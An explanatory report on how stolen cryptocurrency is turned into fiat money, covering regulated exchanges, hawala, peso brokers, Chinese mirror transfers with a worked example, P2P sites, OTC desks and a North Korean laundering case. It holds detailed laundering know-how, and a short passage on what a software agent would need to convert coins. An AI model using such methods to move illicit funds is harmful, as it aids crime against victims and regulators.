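# Turning illicit cryptocurrency into ordinary money: brokers, cash couriers and underground banks

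## What cashing out is, and why it is harder than stealing

Cashing out means exchanging cryptocurrency for fiat money, the state-issued money people hold as banknotes or bank balances. A place or person that provides this exchange is called an off-ramp. Lawful holders routinely cash out through exchanges, which are companies that buy and sell coins for customers. For someone with stolen coins, cashing out tends to be slower and riskier than the theft. A thief can take coins from another continent in minutes, but landlords, employers and most shops charge or pay in fiat money.

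A recent American case shows the difference. *Guilty Plea and Superseding Indictment Announced in Social Engineering Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2025) describes how, on 18 August 2024, members of a group that had formed on online gaming platforms tricked one victim out of more than 4,100 bitcoin, then worth $263 million. The group needed help to rent the large houses it wanted in Los Angeles and Miami, some of which rented for $40,000 to $80,000 a month. Evan Tangeman, a 22-year-old Californian, used a bulk-cash converter, a dealer who exchanges cryptocurrency for large amounts of cash, and arranged for false names on the leases. In one exchange that August, he helped a member of the group obtain about $3 million in cash for a rental home.

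Tangeman admitted laundering at least $3.5 million, a little over one per cent of the value of that single theft. That figure covers only one launderer, so it does not measure how much the group spent. Prosecutors also say stolen cryptocurrency paid for watches, at least 28 exotic cars and nightclub bills of up to $500,000 an evening, but they do not say which sellers took coins and which took cash.

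Much larger thefts have the same imbalance. North Korean hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit within seconds in February 2025, and the laundering then ran at roughly $100 million a day, according to Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers*. The article, written by employees of TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, presents that pace as alarmingly fast. But at that rate, laundering the full amount would still take about two weeks, and the first phase consisted mostly of moving coins between blockchains. Hundreds of millions of dollars reached probable brokers over the following weeks. The article says only that the brokers likely then paid out fiat money, because payments in banknotes or between bank accounts leave no trace on a blockchain.

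### Wallets, blockchains and stablecoins

A cryptocurrency wallet is a device or program that stores a private key, a random code the owner uses to authorise payments. The wallet does not contain the coins themselves. The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, compares the private key to a password and the matching public key to an e-mail address. Other people can use the public key to send coins, but not to take them. Nobody can replace a lost private key, and the coins it controlled become permanently inaccessible. Most wallets can regenerate their keys from a phrase of 12 or 24 words, so a slip of paper can hold all the information needed to spend a large sum.

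Owners can keep the key themselves, which the SEC calls self-custody, or leave the coins with an exchange that keeps the keys for them. A self-kept ("unhosted") wallet requires no application or identity document. Whoever controls the key can move the coins, and that includes the police. After the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, American investigators gained access to the wallet and recovered 63.7 of them. *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. (Greytak and Burkhart, 2026), uses this case to show that coins are traceable if someone has the means to follow them.

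The coins exist only as entries in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement and that no single participant can easily rewrite. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3*, a survey of laundering methods by Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas (2025), lists what a public blockchain records: the addresses that sent and received coins, the amounts, the fees, the times and the whole history of earlier transfers. Anyone can read this record, although a few blockchains, including Monero's, hide much of it by design. It doesn't include names, so a transaction can be public while the person behind it stays unknown, as Greytak and Burkhart point out. The record is also permanent, which worries a thief because an investigator who connects a name to an address years later can read every past payment from that address.

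Bitcoin's price may also fall before the holder finds a buyer. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer keeps its price equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar. Typically, the issuer takes dollars from its direct customers, creates the same number of coins and promises to buy them back at the same price. USDT, issued by the company Tether, appears most often in the trade described here. In its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, puts the value of all stablecoins in October 2025 at $316 billion. It also cites an estimate by the tracing firm Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84 per cent of the $154 billion in illicit cryptocurrency transactions that year. TRM Labs put the total at $158 billion, and Greytak and Burkhart sensibly treat both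 firms' numbers as indications of scale only.

A holder of USDT usually cannot exchange it for dollars with the issuer. Issuers typically redeem coins only for direct customers, who have passed checks, so everyone else has to find a buyer. Issuers can also freeze particular coins, which makes them unusable even in a wallet the holder controls.

### What a regulated exchange learns about its customers

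The usual buyer is a regulated exchange. A customer opens an account, proves their identity, sends coins to an address the exchange controls, sells them there and withdraws the proceeds to a bank account. The legal duty to establish the customer's identity is called "know your customer", or KYC. FATF also expects exchanges to screen customers against sanctions lists and, under the Travel Rule, to send details of the payer and recipient with a transfer.

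An exchange collects identifying information that the blockchain lacks. Sarkhosh and colleagues mention names, identity documents, internet addresses, device fingerprints and activity logs, all of which investigators can obtain through legal process. Once stolen coins reach an account at the exchange, investigators can use these records to link them to a person.

A case that India's financial intelligence unit contributed to the FATF report on stablecoins shows how much an exchange can infer. An Indian exchange noticed a set of customers who only received USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew rupees to their banks. Their internet addresses pointed to Southeast Asia, and several of them had logged in from the same device. Staff could not reach them by telephone, but reached 21 through a messaging platform and learned that they had jobs such as construction or restaurant work. The unit concluded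 that Indians working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home. Employers paid the wages in cash, in Thai baht or dollars, and a payment service sent the value to India as USDT. The unit placed 241 user locations in or around scam compounds in Cambodia, including compounds it had not known about.

An exchange can also block an account, so a thief who deposits stolen coins there may lose the coins as well as the anonymity. Some criminals use exchanges anyway. In a Canadian case from the same report, a drug network bought cryptocurrency at a regulated exchange, moved it through wallets that a shell company controlled, and cashed out partly through OTC brokers and partly through regulated exchanges. Some of the money came back as supposed investment proceeds. The network wanted the exchange's access to banks while hiding whose money it was, but the financial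 intelligence unit's disclosures helped the police trace the network.

Exchanges also differ a good deal in how strictly they check customers' identities. In its July update on virtual assets, FATF (2026) describes offshore exchanges that relax these checks and use the money they save on compliance to offer better prices. Of the jurisdictions that answered its survey, 83 per cent had passed Travel Rule laws, but almost half of those had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under them. An exchange with weak checks still has records and a bank, though, and it may need accounts at stricter exchanges to get fiat money at all.

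### Laundering, and what an intermediary sells

Money laundering means processing criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from. The UNODC, the United Nations' drugs and crime office, teaches students the usual description, which has three stages. Placement moves the funds away from direct association with the crime, often by getting banknotes into the financial system. Layering disguises the trail, typically through a series of transfers. Integration returns the money to the criminal from a source that looks lawful.

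Real cases merge, skip or repeat these stages, as the UNODC cautions. Sarkhosh and colleagues note that cryptocurrency thefts may skip placement because the proceeds begin as coins, in which case laundering starts with layering and ends with a cash-out or a purchase. Unlike a street drug dealer, who needs to get banknotes into the system, a hacker starts inside it and needs to get something out.

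Layering on a blockchain requires only keys and transactions. Integration involves other people, which gives human intermediaries something to sell. They provide fiat money, and may also provide a name to put on a lease or the use of a bank account belonging to a money mule, a person who lets other people's money pass through an account in their own name.

Local presence is also worth paying for. The IRS's *California money launderer sentenced in D.C. to 70 months* (2026) describes how Tangeman dealt with estate agents in Los Angeles to secure houses valued at $4 million to nearly $9 million. The tenants were unemployed and often under 20, and they feared that such high rents would attract the police. The Miami Herald reported that a teenage witness at another defendant's trial described a class of "fixers" who found homes, cars and clothes for young people with new cryptocurrency fortunes.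 In other cities, including Hong Kong, shops provide the local presence through crypto-to-cash desks, which Greytak and Burkhart call "physical-world off-ramps".

Finally, the thief pays the dealer to take on risk, which makes a fee that looks high for changing money easier to understand. After the exchange, the thief has banknotes, while the dealer has coins that have a public history and that an issuer may freeze. The dealer also has to meet people, handle cash and keep accounts open, any of which can lead to arrest. Tangeman took his pay in commissions and cars, including a Lamborghini, and in April 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

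### Four kinds of intermediary

An over-the-counter (OTC) broker trades cryptocurrency directly with a client rather than through an exchange's public order book. The business can be lawful, and Lawfare describes Chinese brokers who used legitimate high-volume trading as cover while selling coins for North Korea.

A P2P (person-to-person) trader buys cryptocurrency from other individuals and sells it to them, often after a website has matched them. The buyer pays the seller directly, for example by bank transfer, so the ordinary money doesn't have to pass through an exchange's account.

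A cash courier collects, carries or hands over banknotes for a launderer. The launderer can send cryptocurrency to another country almost instantly, but somebody has to carry banknotes there.

An underground banker moves value between countries by offsetting debts with other unlicensed brokers, so no money crosses a border. In a mirror transfer, for example, the banker takes in dollars in the United States while a partner pays out the equivalent in China.

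One person may fill several of these roles. In Lawfare's account of cartel money, for example, the broker collects the cash in the United States and arranges the matching payment in China, often in cryptocurrency. Some roles also depend on others. According to FATF, unlicensed OTC brokers typically demand stablecoins, so a thief with bitcoin has to convert it first.

All four are people, who can carry a bag and put their name on an account. A software agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, has no body, legal name or bank account. Whether it can manage without them depends on whether it is trying to hold value, spend it or convert it.

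Holding cryptocurrency requires a private key and somewhere to keep it. The SEC's description of self-custody does not list a person's name, a bank or a broker as requirements, but an actor who holds stablecoins still risks having the issuer freeze them.

Coins can be spent directly only if a seller accepts them. FATF reports cases in which buyers used stablecoins to obtain prohibited goods without cashing out, including in North Korean dealings in military equipment. It is much less clear how common this is for ordinary goods and services. A payment between two self-kept wallets involves no company with a duty to report it. In FATF's 2026 survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated such payments considered them high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected figures on them. A seller who accepts coins may still owe rent and wages in fiat money, in which case someone has to cash out later.

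To convert cryptocurrency into fiat money, the actor needs a counterparty who has fiat and is willing to exchange it. A regulated exchange will do this for a customer with a verified identity and a bank account. An actor without those has to find one of the four intermediaries, or a person willing to let the actor use their name.

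## Underground banking before cryptocurrency, to 2016

Underground bankers moved value between countries long before cryptocurrency existed. They need a trusted partner in each place and some cash at both ends. They can also choose which customer pays for the service, which is how some of today's networks can charge almost nothing to launder drug money.

### Hawala and flying money

Hawala, from the Arabic word for a transfer, is a system of this kind historically associated with South Asia and the Middle East. *Hawala* (El-Qorchi, 2002), an article in the International Monetary Fund's quarterly magazine, describes a standard transaction. Suppose a driver in Dubai wants to send money to his mother in Lahore. He hands dirhams to a dealer, known as a hawaladar, and receives a code, which he passes on to her. The dealer tells a partner in Lahore how much to pay. His mother gives the partner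 the code and collects rupees.

The partner pays her out of his own cash reserves, as Han and Ireland explained in the *World Customs Journal* in 2013. No money has moved between the two cities, but the Dubai dealer now owes the Lahore dealer.

One way to settle that debt is to find customers who want the opposite transfer, which El-Qorchi calls reverse hawala. In his example, a parent in a country with currency controls needs to pay a son's university fees abroad. The parent gives local money to the dealer at home, and a dealer abroad pays the son. If, in a hypothetical week, Dubai customers send $100,000 to Lahore and Lahore customers send $80,000 to Dubai, the dealers have only $20,000 left to settle. They can pass that balance to a larger dealer, who combines the debts of many small ones, or settle it in goods, with the Dubai dealer paying for a shipment that the Lahore dealer imports.

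China had its own version, fei ch'ien or "flying money". Tang dynasty merchants who sold goods in the capital could leave the proceeds there and draw an equal sum in their home province instead of carrying heavy coins home. The World Bank and IMF's *Informal Funds Transfer Systems* (2003) traces fei ch'ien, hawala and the Indian hundi to trade between distant regions where banks were weak or absent. Lawfare reports that people sometimes call today's informal Chinese banking channels by the same name, in its modern spelling "fei qian".

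In El-Qorchi's account, the main users of hawala are migrant workers sending wages home. They pay less than a bank would charge, because a hawaladar has few overheads and often runs another small business from the same premises. The money often arrives in less than a day, even in a remote village. The World Bank and IMF study avoids the term "underground banking", partly because dealers in some communities work openly. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, likewise says that informal transfer systems are not inherently illicit. It makes this point in an advisory about one criminal use of them, by Chinese money-laundering networks. These are loose groups of professional launderers tied to Chinese underground banking.

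Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the lawful or the criminal business. A World Bank and IMF simulation for 15 countries suggested that informal transfers declined as governments liberalised their financial systems. But the simulation left out criminal use, and according to the study, criminals can be expected to turn to informal channels however good the banks are. Cheaper bank transfers might therefore persuade the driver in Dubai to use a bank without affecting a drug trafficker's choice.

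### What makes a dealer pay

The code proves that the right person has come to collect, but the dealer can still refuse to hand over the money. A court may not help, since there is little paperwork and some countries prohibit hawala.

El-Qorchi attributes migrants' trust in hawaladars to kinship, ethnic ties and village solidarity. Their families and neighbours know the dealer. Some hawaladars also trust migrants enough to have the money delivered before being paid.

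Repeat business gives dealers a further reason to be honest. A dealer who keeps a payment loses the customers and partners who would have brought in fees for years. This deters cheating only if others hear about it and the future fees are worth more than the payment. It should therefore work best in a community where people talk, and for sums that are small compared with the dealer's usual turnover.

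Both conditions are harder to meet with drug money, because a single delivery can be very large and the parties may not come from the same village. Chinese networks still rely heavily on personal ties. The U.S. Treasury's *2024 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes them as insular and often decentralised, and cites law-enforcement and press reports that many members come from Fujian province or have close ties to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026), which draws on earlier Treasury assessments, the networks also promise to pay the client even if thieves or the police take the cash. No court would enforce that promise, but a drug cartel can enforce it with violence.

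### Drug dollars and the peso brokers

The cocaine trade gave brokers two new groups of customers to match. Colombian traffickers had banknotes in American cities and needed pesos at home. Colombian importers had pesos and wanted dollars to pay American suppliers, preferably without the tax and customs authorities finding out. In what became known as the Black Market Peso Exchange, a broker served both groups while the dollars stayed in the United States. The broker bought the traffickers' dollars at a discount, paid them pesos in Colombia, and used the dollars to pay the importers' American suppliers for goods sent to Colombia.

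FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) describes a Mexican form of this trade. A peso broker buys a cartel's dollars at a discount and has people deposit the cash in an American bank account. The broker then uses the account to buy goods, a Mexican business sells them for pesos, and the pesos go to the cartel. The trade both moves the value and makes the money look plausibly like business income.

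This method is slow because somebody has to ship and sell the goods. *Inside the Cartels and Chinese Money Laundering Networks Driving Criminal Economies* (2026), a guide for banks from the Institute for Financial Integrity, says the laundered money may take weeks to reach the cartel.

The peso broker also has little bargaining power when selling dollars. Mexico does not restrict the sale of dollars or their transfer in or out of the country, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Mexico Country Commercial Guide*. An importer can buy them from a bank at the market rate. Avoiding tax may make a broker's dollars more attractive, but the importer has little other reason to pay extra for them, so most of the broker's margin has to come from the discount that the cartel accepts. A broker whose buyers would pay well above the market rate would need only a small discount.

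### The Mexican and Chinese currency rules

Until 2010, cartels could smuggle banknotes into Mexico and deposit them in banks there. According to FinCEN (2012), Mexican institutions took the deposits, wired money to their accounts at American banks, and shipped the surplus banknotes back to the United States.

Mexico's finance ministry restricted those deposits in June 2010. FinCEN's *Newly Released Mexican Regulations Imposing Restrictions on Mexican Banks* (2010) gives the original terms. An individual with a bank account could deposit up to $4,000 in dollar banknotes a month. Companies could deposit dollar banknotes only if they were based or did most of their business near the American border, in the Baja California peninsula or in a tourist area. Electronic transfers were exempt, and the ministry expected little harm to migrants' families because more than 96 per cent of remittances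 already arrived that way. The limit was severe for a cartel, since one account holder would need almost 21 years to deposit $1 million.

The June 2010 terms set the limit for the exempted businesses at $7,000 a month. It had risen to $14,000 by the time the government revised the rule in 2014. Associated Press' *Mexico lifts limit on businesses dollar deposits* (2014) dates the $14,000 limit to 2010 too, so the ministry probably doubled it within months. President Enrique Peña Nieto said the restriction had hurt honest firms. After the revision, border companies could exceed the limit if they had operated for at least three years, let the authorities monitor their transactions and proved that they needed to. The monthly limit for individuals stayed at $4,000.

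FinCEN warned in 2010 that criminals who could no longer deposit their dollars in Mexico might launder more of them inside the United States. In 2012 it reported a significant fall in the dollar banknotes returning from Mexico, and in 2014 it found drug cash passing through American accounts into trade. The warning seems to have been right, although the fall in banknote shipments does not by itself show where the missing notes went.

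China lets each citizen convert renminbi, its currency, into only about $50,000 of foreign money a year, so moving $1 million in savings abroad would take 20 years of allowances. Sending renminbi abroad directly requires official approval. FinCEN says China introduced strict controls in 2016, after a surge of money leaving the country, while the U.S. Treasury dates the $50,000 cap to 2017. The cap is older than either date, and in 2016 the authorities mainly began applying it more strictly.

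The Institute for Financial Integrity lists several reasons people want more than that: relatives' tuition and living costs, investment, restrictions on private business, and worry about politics or war. Buyers may have earned their renminbi lawfully and still break Chinese law by moving it. They may also know nothing about where the dollars come from.

FinCEN says the two rules drove the rise of the Chinese networks "in part", and the dates support that wording. The Congressional Research Service finds public American reports of Chinese networks working for Mexican cartels from at least 2017, soon after China's tightening but seven years after Mexico's. In 2014 FinCEN was still describing peso brokers. The most likely explanation is that Mexico's rule left more cash in American cities, and China's then supplied customers who would pay a premium for it there. But officials may not notice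 a trade until years after it begins, so the order of the reports is only modest evidence about cause.

### One mirror transfer, step by step

The customers on the two sides of a mirror transfer often do not know about each other. The example below follows the sequence FinCEN describes, but its numbers are invented. One dollar is worth 20 pesos or 7 renminbi throughout. The broker's network has partners in the United States, Mexico and China, and begins with 20 million pesos in Mexico. It charges the cartel 1 per cent and the buyer of the dollars 10 per cent.

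1. The cartel gives the network's American partner $1,000,000 in drug cash.
2. The Mexican partner pays the cartel 19.8 million pesos, which is $1,000,000 less the 1 per cent fee.
3. A person in China who wants $1,000,000 abroad pays the Chinese partner 7.7 million renminbi. The dollars are worth 7 million, and the other 0.7 million is the fee.
4. The American partner makes the $1,000,000 available to that buyer in the United States.
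5. An importer in Mexico who owes money to a Chinese supplier buys 7 million renminbi from the network for 20 million pesos.

The table shows what each party holds or is owed after each step (m = million, RMB = renminbi).

| After step | Cartel | Broker's network | Buyer of dollars | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1m | 20m pesos | 7.7m RMB | 20m pesos |
| 1. Cash handed over | Is owed 19.8m pesos | $1m and 20m pesos; owes 19.8m pesos | 7.7m RMB | 20m pesos |
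| 2. Pesos paid out | 19.8m pesos | $1m and 0.2m pesos | 7.7m RMB | 20m pesos |
| 3. Renminbi paid in | 19.8m pesos | $1m, 0.2m pesos and 7.7m RMB; owes $1m | Is owed $1m | 20m pesos |
| 4. Dollars delivered | 19.8m pesos | 0.2m pesos and 7.7m RMB | $1m | 20m pesos |
| 5. Renminbi sold | 19.8m pesos | 20.2m pesos and 0.7m RMB | $1m | 7m RMB |

The importer uses the renminbi to pay the supplier. The dollars stay in the United States, the pesos in Mexico and the renminbi in China, so only ordinary goods cross a border. The network has its original 20 million pesos back and can repeat the process.

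Its profit is 0.2 million pesos ($10,000) from the cartel and 0.7 million renminbi ($100,000) from the buyer of dollars, so about 91 per cent comes from the buyer. Wages for the people who collect and deposit the cash have to come out of the total.

The U.S. Treasury notes that in practice these exchanges rarely match one for one and often involve several people and currencies. The cartel may prefer to leave its share in China and buy chemicals or goods there, and cryptocurrency can replace one of the payments.

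The network takes its largest risk at step 2, when it has paid out pesos worth $990,000 and holds only drug cash in an American city in return. If the police seize the cash, the network needs nine more successful transfers to make up the loss, before expenses. If it earned only the cartel's 1 per cent, it would need 99. The buyers' fees therefore make it much easier to guarantee the cartel's money.

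### Why the cartel pays so little

In the example, the network could charge the cartel nothing and still earn $100,000. An older type of launderer, without buyers who pay a premium, would have to charge the cartel 10 per cent to earn as much. According to FinCEN, the networks' prices are low because most of their revenue comes from selling the cash to Chinese citizens at a high rate. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* also says that steady demand for foreign currency lets brokers charge the buyers high fees and charge criminals less than other launderers do.

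Actual percentages are scarce. In January 2026 the Institute for Financial Integrity put fees at 5 to 10 per cent for the cartels' own launderers and 0 to 2 per cent for Chinese mirror transfers. The institute compiled these ranges from public sources and gives no separate dates for the two groups, so they do not show how fees changed over time or what Colombian peso brokers charged in earlier decades.

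Official descriptions are consistent with this but give no figures. The Treasury's 2022 assessment, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said Chinese networks charged less than traditional money brokers, and the 2024 edition called their commissions for Mexican cartels "nearly non-existent". These statements rest largely on what American law enforcement told the Treasury, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The fee the Chinese buyer pays matters most to the business, but it is even less well documented. FinCEN calls it "significant", and the 10 per cent in the example is only a guess at what that might mean.

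This pricing is much older than the Chinese networks. In 2002 El-Qorchi reported that hawaladars sometimes waived the fee for migrants, to attract their foreign currency, and charged more to customers who were evading currency controls. Those higher fees often covered all of a dealer's expenses. Like a cartel with dollars, a migrant with dirhams brings foreign currency that somebody else cannot easily buy.

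In the World Bank and IMF simulation, the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates was a key part of the incentive to use hawala. A wide gap lets a dealer give the supplier of foreign currency a good rate and still profit from the buyer. The low fee the cartels pay therefore depends on conditions in China as well as the launderers' skill. If China let its citizens buy dollars freely, the premium would shrink and the networks would have to charge the cartels more or accept a smaller profit. The same would happen if the supply of drug cash outgrew demand for it.

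## Person-to-person traders and the first broker desks, 2011 to 2020

Bitcoin launched in 2009, and people could send it across a border without a partner in the receiving country. Holders who wanted ordinary money and did not use an exchange had to find a buyer themselves, and websites soon offered to connect them with one.

### Selling coins to strangers

LocalBitcoins, a Finnish site that opened in June 2012, became a leading marketplace of this kind. At its height, its users traded more than $100 million a week, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Exchange LocalBitcoins To Shut Down, Citing Market Conditions*. A seller posted an offer with a price and a payment method. When a buyer accepted, the site held the seller's coins in escrow and released them to the buyer once the seller confirmed that the payment had arrived.

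LocalBitcoins held coins but never the ordinary money, which kept it outside most countries' financial regulation. *Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows* (Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff, 2023) found trades in 163 currencies on LocalBitcoins and its competitor Paxful. No other cryptocurrency exchange served most of those currencies.

Escrow protected a buyer from a seller who took the money and kept the coins. It protected sellers less well, because a bank might reverse a transfer after the seller had released the coins, and nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. Sellers therefore cared about a buyer's record on the site. A reporter who opened an account for BreakerMag's *OG Exchange LocalBitcoins Is Moving Away From Anonymity* had to give a name, telephone number and country, but no identity document. The site limited the reporter's escrow to 0.35 bitcoin until the reporter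 had built up a "reputation" through more trades.

A trader's good rating worked much like a hawala broker's reputation in a village, but a trader who had never shown an identity document could more easily start again under another name.

Users could also meet and pay in cash. Some found each other through the site, cancelled the trade there and completed it in person to avoid the fee of about 1 per cent. This saved $1 on a $100 trade, too little to justify the trip, but $500 on a $50,000 trade. Graf von Luckner and colleagues give this as one reason the average recorded trade was only $148. The sites' records therefore probably miss many of the larger sales, including those of most interest to launderers.

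### Identity checks and closure

LocalBitcoins removed in-person cash trades on 1 June 2019, citing its duties under Finnish money-laundering law, according to The Block's *LocalBitcoins confirms removal of in-person cash trades*. It introduced new identity checks on 1 September.

Reports differ on how many users left. FXStreet's *LocalBitcoins trading volumes fell by 30% due to KYC procedures* (2019) reported that volumes fell more than 30 per cent in under a month. The following June, CoinDesk's *LocalBitcoins Volume Holds Steady Despite Stricter Compliance Procedures* found no noticeable drop. CoinDesk's report covered a year and FXStreet's a few weeks, so an early fall may have been temporary.

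The Block's *P2P crypto exchange LocalBitcoins receives most criminal funds, says CipherTrace* reports that CipherTrace, a tracing firm, ranked Finnish exchanges first for receiving criminal bitcoin in 2020 and attributed over 99 per cent of their share to LocalBitcoins. LocalBitcoins replied that transactions from darknet markets, hidden websites selling mostly illegal goods, had fallen by more than 70 per cent since its identity checks began. The company had an obvious interest in reporting a large fall, but a fall is plausible. A competitor that did not check identities told CoinDesk that it had gained some relatively large traders over the same year, so part of the trade had probably just moved to other platforms.

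The checks were also imperfect. In *Penalty payment of EUR 500,000 to LocalBitcoins Oy* (2025), Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, announced a fine for failing to identify customers and verify their identities. The company had already closed the site in 2023, blaming market conditions. LocalMonero, a similar site for the privacy-focused coin Monero, closed in 2024.

*Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) describes how regulation and the loss of exchanges pushed users towards trading systems with no central operator. Software can handle the matching and escrow in these systems, but a person still has to supply the buyer's ordinary money, either from a bank account or in cash.

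### What a broker desk does

Large holders face a different problem, because a big sale on a public exchange pushes the price down. Suppose a holder wants to sell 200 bitcoin, and the highest bids are for 50 coins at $10,000, 50 at $9,900 and 100 at $9,700. Selling everything at once uses up all three bids and brings in $1,965,000, or $9,825 a coin. Other traders see the price fall and may lower their own bids.

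An OTC desk offers one price for the whole amount. If it quotes $9,900 per coin for 200 bitcoin, the holder receives $1,980,000 and knows the price in advance. The desk can then resell the coins gradually or find a single large buyer. It earns $12,000 if it resells them at an average of $9,960, but it loses money if the price falls below $9,900 before it can sell. To cover that risk, a desk quotes a lower price for buying than for selling, and the difference is its spread.

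All of this can be done openly. In the United States, FinCEN's guidance of March 2013 classified businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money as money transmitters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020) states that such businesses must register and may not transmit money they know to be criminal.

An unlicensed broker can offer a similar service through personal accounts at a large exchange. The client sends coins to the broker, who sells them there, withdraws the proceeds to a bank and pays the client. The exchange has checked the broker's identity but may never learn about the client, who uses the exchange's buyers and banking connections without opening an account.

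The broker hides the client by trading as the exchange's customer, and to the exchange this can look like one person who trades a great deal. A lawful dealer's account may look similar, so volume alone is a poor test. However, Sarkhosh and colleagues note that the exchange's records make it harder to keep the two sides of such a trade apart.

### Why the price depends on place and history

A broker's profit also depends on where the buyer lives. *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (Makarov and Schoar, 2019) compared prices on 34 exchanges in 19 countries. During the boom of December 2017 to February 2018, bitcoin cost about 40 per cent more in South Korea than in the United States for several days. The average gap between exchanges in the same country was typically no more than 1 per cent.

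Traders could in principle profit from the Korean gap, and so narrow it, by buying coins in America and selling them in Korea. A coin bought for $10,000 would have sold for the equivalent of $14,000 in won. To repeat the trade, the seller had to turn the won into dollars and get them out of the country. Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders, can make that step slow or impossible.

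Makarov and Schoar found that price gaps in relatively closed countries tended to widen and narrow together. The gaps were about a tenth as large when people on the same exchanges traded one cryptocurrency for another, which is stronger evidence that capital controls contributed to them. Doubts about an exchange's safety should affect both kinds of trade, whereas controls restrict only ordinary money. Controls don't fully explain the gaps, because large institutions could reportedly get around them. The two economists concluded that too little money was available to exploit the gaps.

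The premium has the same source as the one Chinese buyers pay for cartel dollars, and China had many potential customers for bitcoin. In December 2016, trades in renminbi made up 98 per cent of all bitcoin exchange activity, according to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018), although much of that may have been speculation. The Chinese authorities acted against the exchanges in 2017 and banned OTC and person-to-person trading in early 2018.

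A coin's history can lower its price. A buyer who knows that coins are stolen has to allow for the chance that an exchange or issuer will block them. For example, if the buyer puts that chance at 15 per cent, $100 of the coins is worth at most $85, and less after accounting for the risk of arrest. Sellers on Telegram later advertised such discounted coins as "Black U". A buyer who does not know the history has no reason to ask for a discount, so a broker can profit both by buying at a discount from a thief and by selling at a premium to someone who wants to move savings abroad.

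### Measuring the money that crossed borders

Price gaps are only indirect evidence that people used bitcoin to get around capital controls. Graf von Luckner and colleagues looked for direct evidence in 128 million trades, worth $19 billion, made on LocalBitcoins and Paxful between March 2017 and May 2022.

The researchers looked for transfers by matching trades of the same unusual amount of bitcoin. Someone changing dollars into Venezuelan bolivars this way would buy bitcoin and resell the same amount for bolivars as soon as possible, because the price might fall while they waited. On 15 March 2021, LocalBitcoins recorded a dollar trade of 0.01157996 bitcoin, worth $700 at the time. Forty-six minutes later, it recorded a trade of exactly the same amount for bolivars. The researchers treated such pairs as probable transfers if the two trades took place within five hours.

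Some pairs will match by chance. If a given amount makes up a share *p* of all trades, the chance that it turns up again among *N* other trades is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The two sites together averaged about 14,000 trades every five hours. At that volume, an amount that accounts for one trade in ten million has about a 0.14 per cent chance of a repeat. The round figure of 0.001 bitcoin appeared in more than 107,000 trades, so a repeat is almost certain and the researchers can learn nothing from it. They excluded any amount whose chance of a random match was 5 per cent or more, then subtracted the number of matches still expected by chance.

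These corrections lowered the share of trades with a match from 14 per cent to an estimated 11.1 per cent. Paxful's data included the traders' locations, which indicated that about 90 per cent of the matched transfers crossed a border. Just over half of these had dollars on both sides and would have looked domestic from the currencies alone. Among those, the most common country pair was the United States and Nigeria.

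The researchers call 11.1 per cent a conservative minimum, and they were able to check it against a three-day power cut across most of Venezuela in March 2019. Judging by the matches, the loss of Venezuelan partners should have reduced trading in Peruvian soles by about 2.3 per cent, but it fell by around 60 per cent. This suggests that the method misses a great deal, although 60 per cent is not a good estimate of the true share because the blackout may also have discouraged other traders by leaving fewer people to deal with.

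The study gives better evidence that money moved than of why it moved. A matched pair could be a migrant sending wages home or someone illegally moving savings abroad. Countries with strict controls appeared unusually often, and in Argentina trading in pesos grew alongside the black-market price of dollars after the government tightened controls in 2019. Both facts suggest evasion, but they do not show how much of the total it explains.

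Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2020), in *Capital Flight*, identified traders who bought bitcoin at Chinese exchanges and sold it at foreign ones, and found that these trades made up almost a third of Chinese exchange volume. For a later period, Chainalysis estimated that $50 billion in cryptocurrency had moved from East Asian addresses to other regions in a year. According to PYMNTS's *$50B In Cryptocurrency Moved Out Of China*, the firm considered this an absolute ceiling for capital flight and thought it highly unlikely that all of it qualified.

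### Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong

In March 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with converting stolen cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers. The charges are allegations, but the court papers describe an unlicensed broker's business in unusual detail.

The theft began when an employee of a cryptocurrency exchange, which prosecutors do not name, downloaded malicious software while e-mailing with a supposed client. The software gave the hackers the exchange's private keys. They took 10,778 bitcoin, 218,790 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and smaller amounts of five other coins. The forfeiture complaint puts the loss at nearly $250 million, though its itemised list adds up to $234 million.

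The complaint dates the theft to mid-2018. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group* dates it to April. April fits better because the complaint also records stolen bitcoin reaching another exchange on 10 May.

The hackers first moved the coins through accounts at four other exchanges. To pass the identity checks, they submitted altered photographs of people holding documents. Two of the pictures, supposedly of a South Korean and a German, showed different faces on the same body in a white T-shirt. Another exchange asked for a video call, and the account holder refused. After withdrawing the coins as bitcoin, the hackers used a program to pass them through hundreds of transactions. Most of the stolen bitcoin ended up in four accounts Tian and Li held at two further exchanges.

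The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) puts the two men's transactions between July 2018 and April 2019 at $100.8 million. The Treasury gives a similar total, with about $91 million from the 2018 theft and $9.5 million from another. The complaint also traces money to Tian's accounts from a South Korean exchange that hackers had robbed in December 2017.

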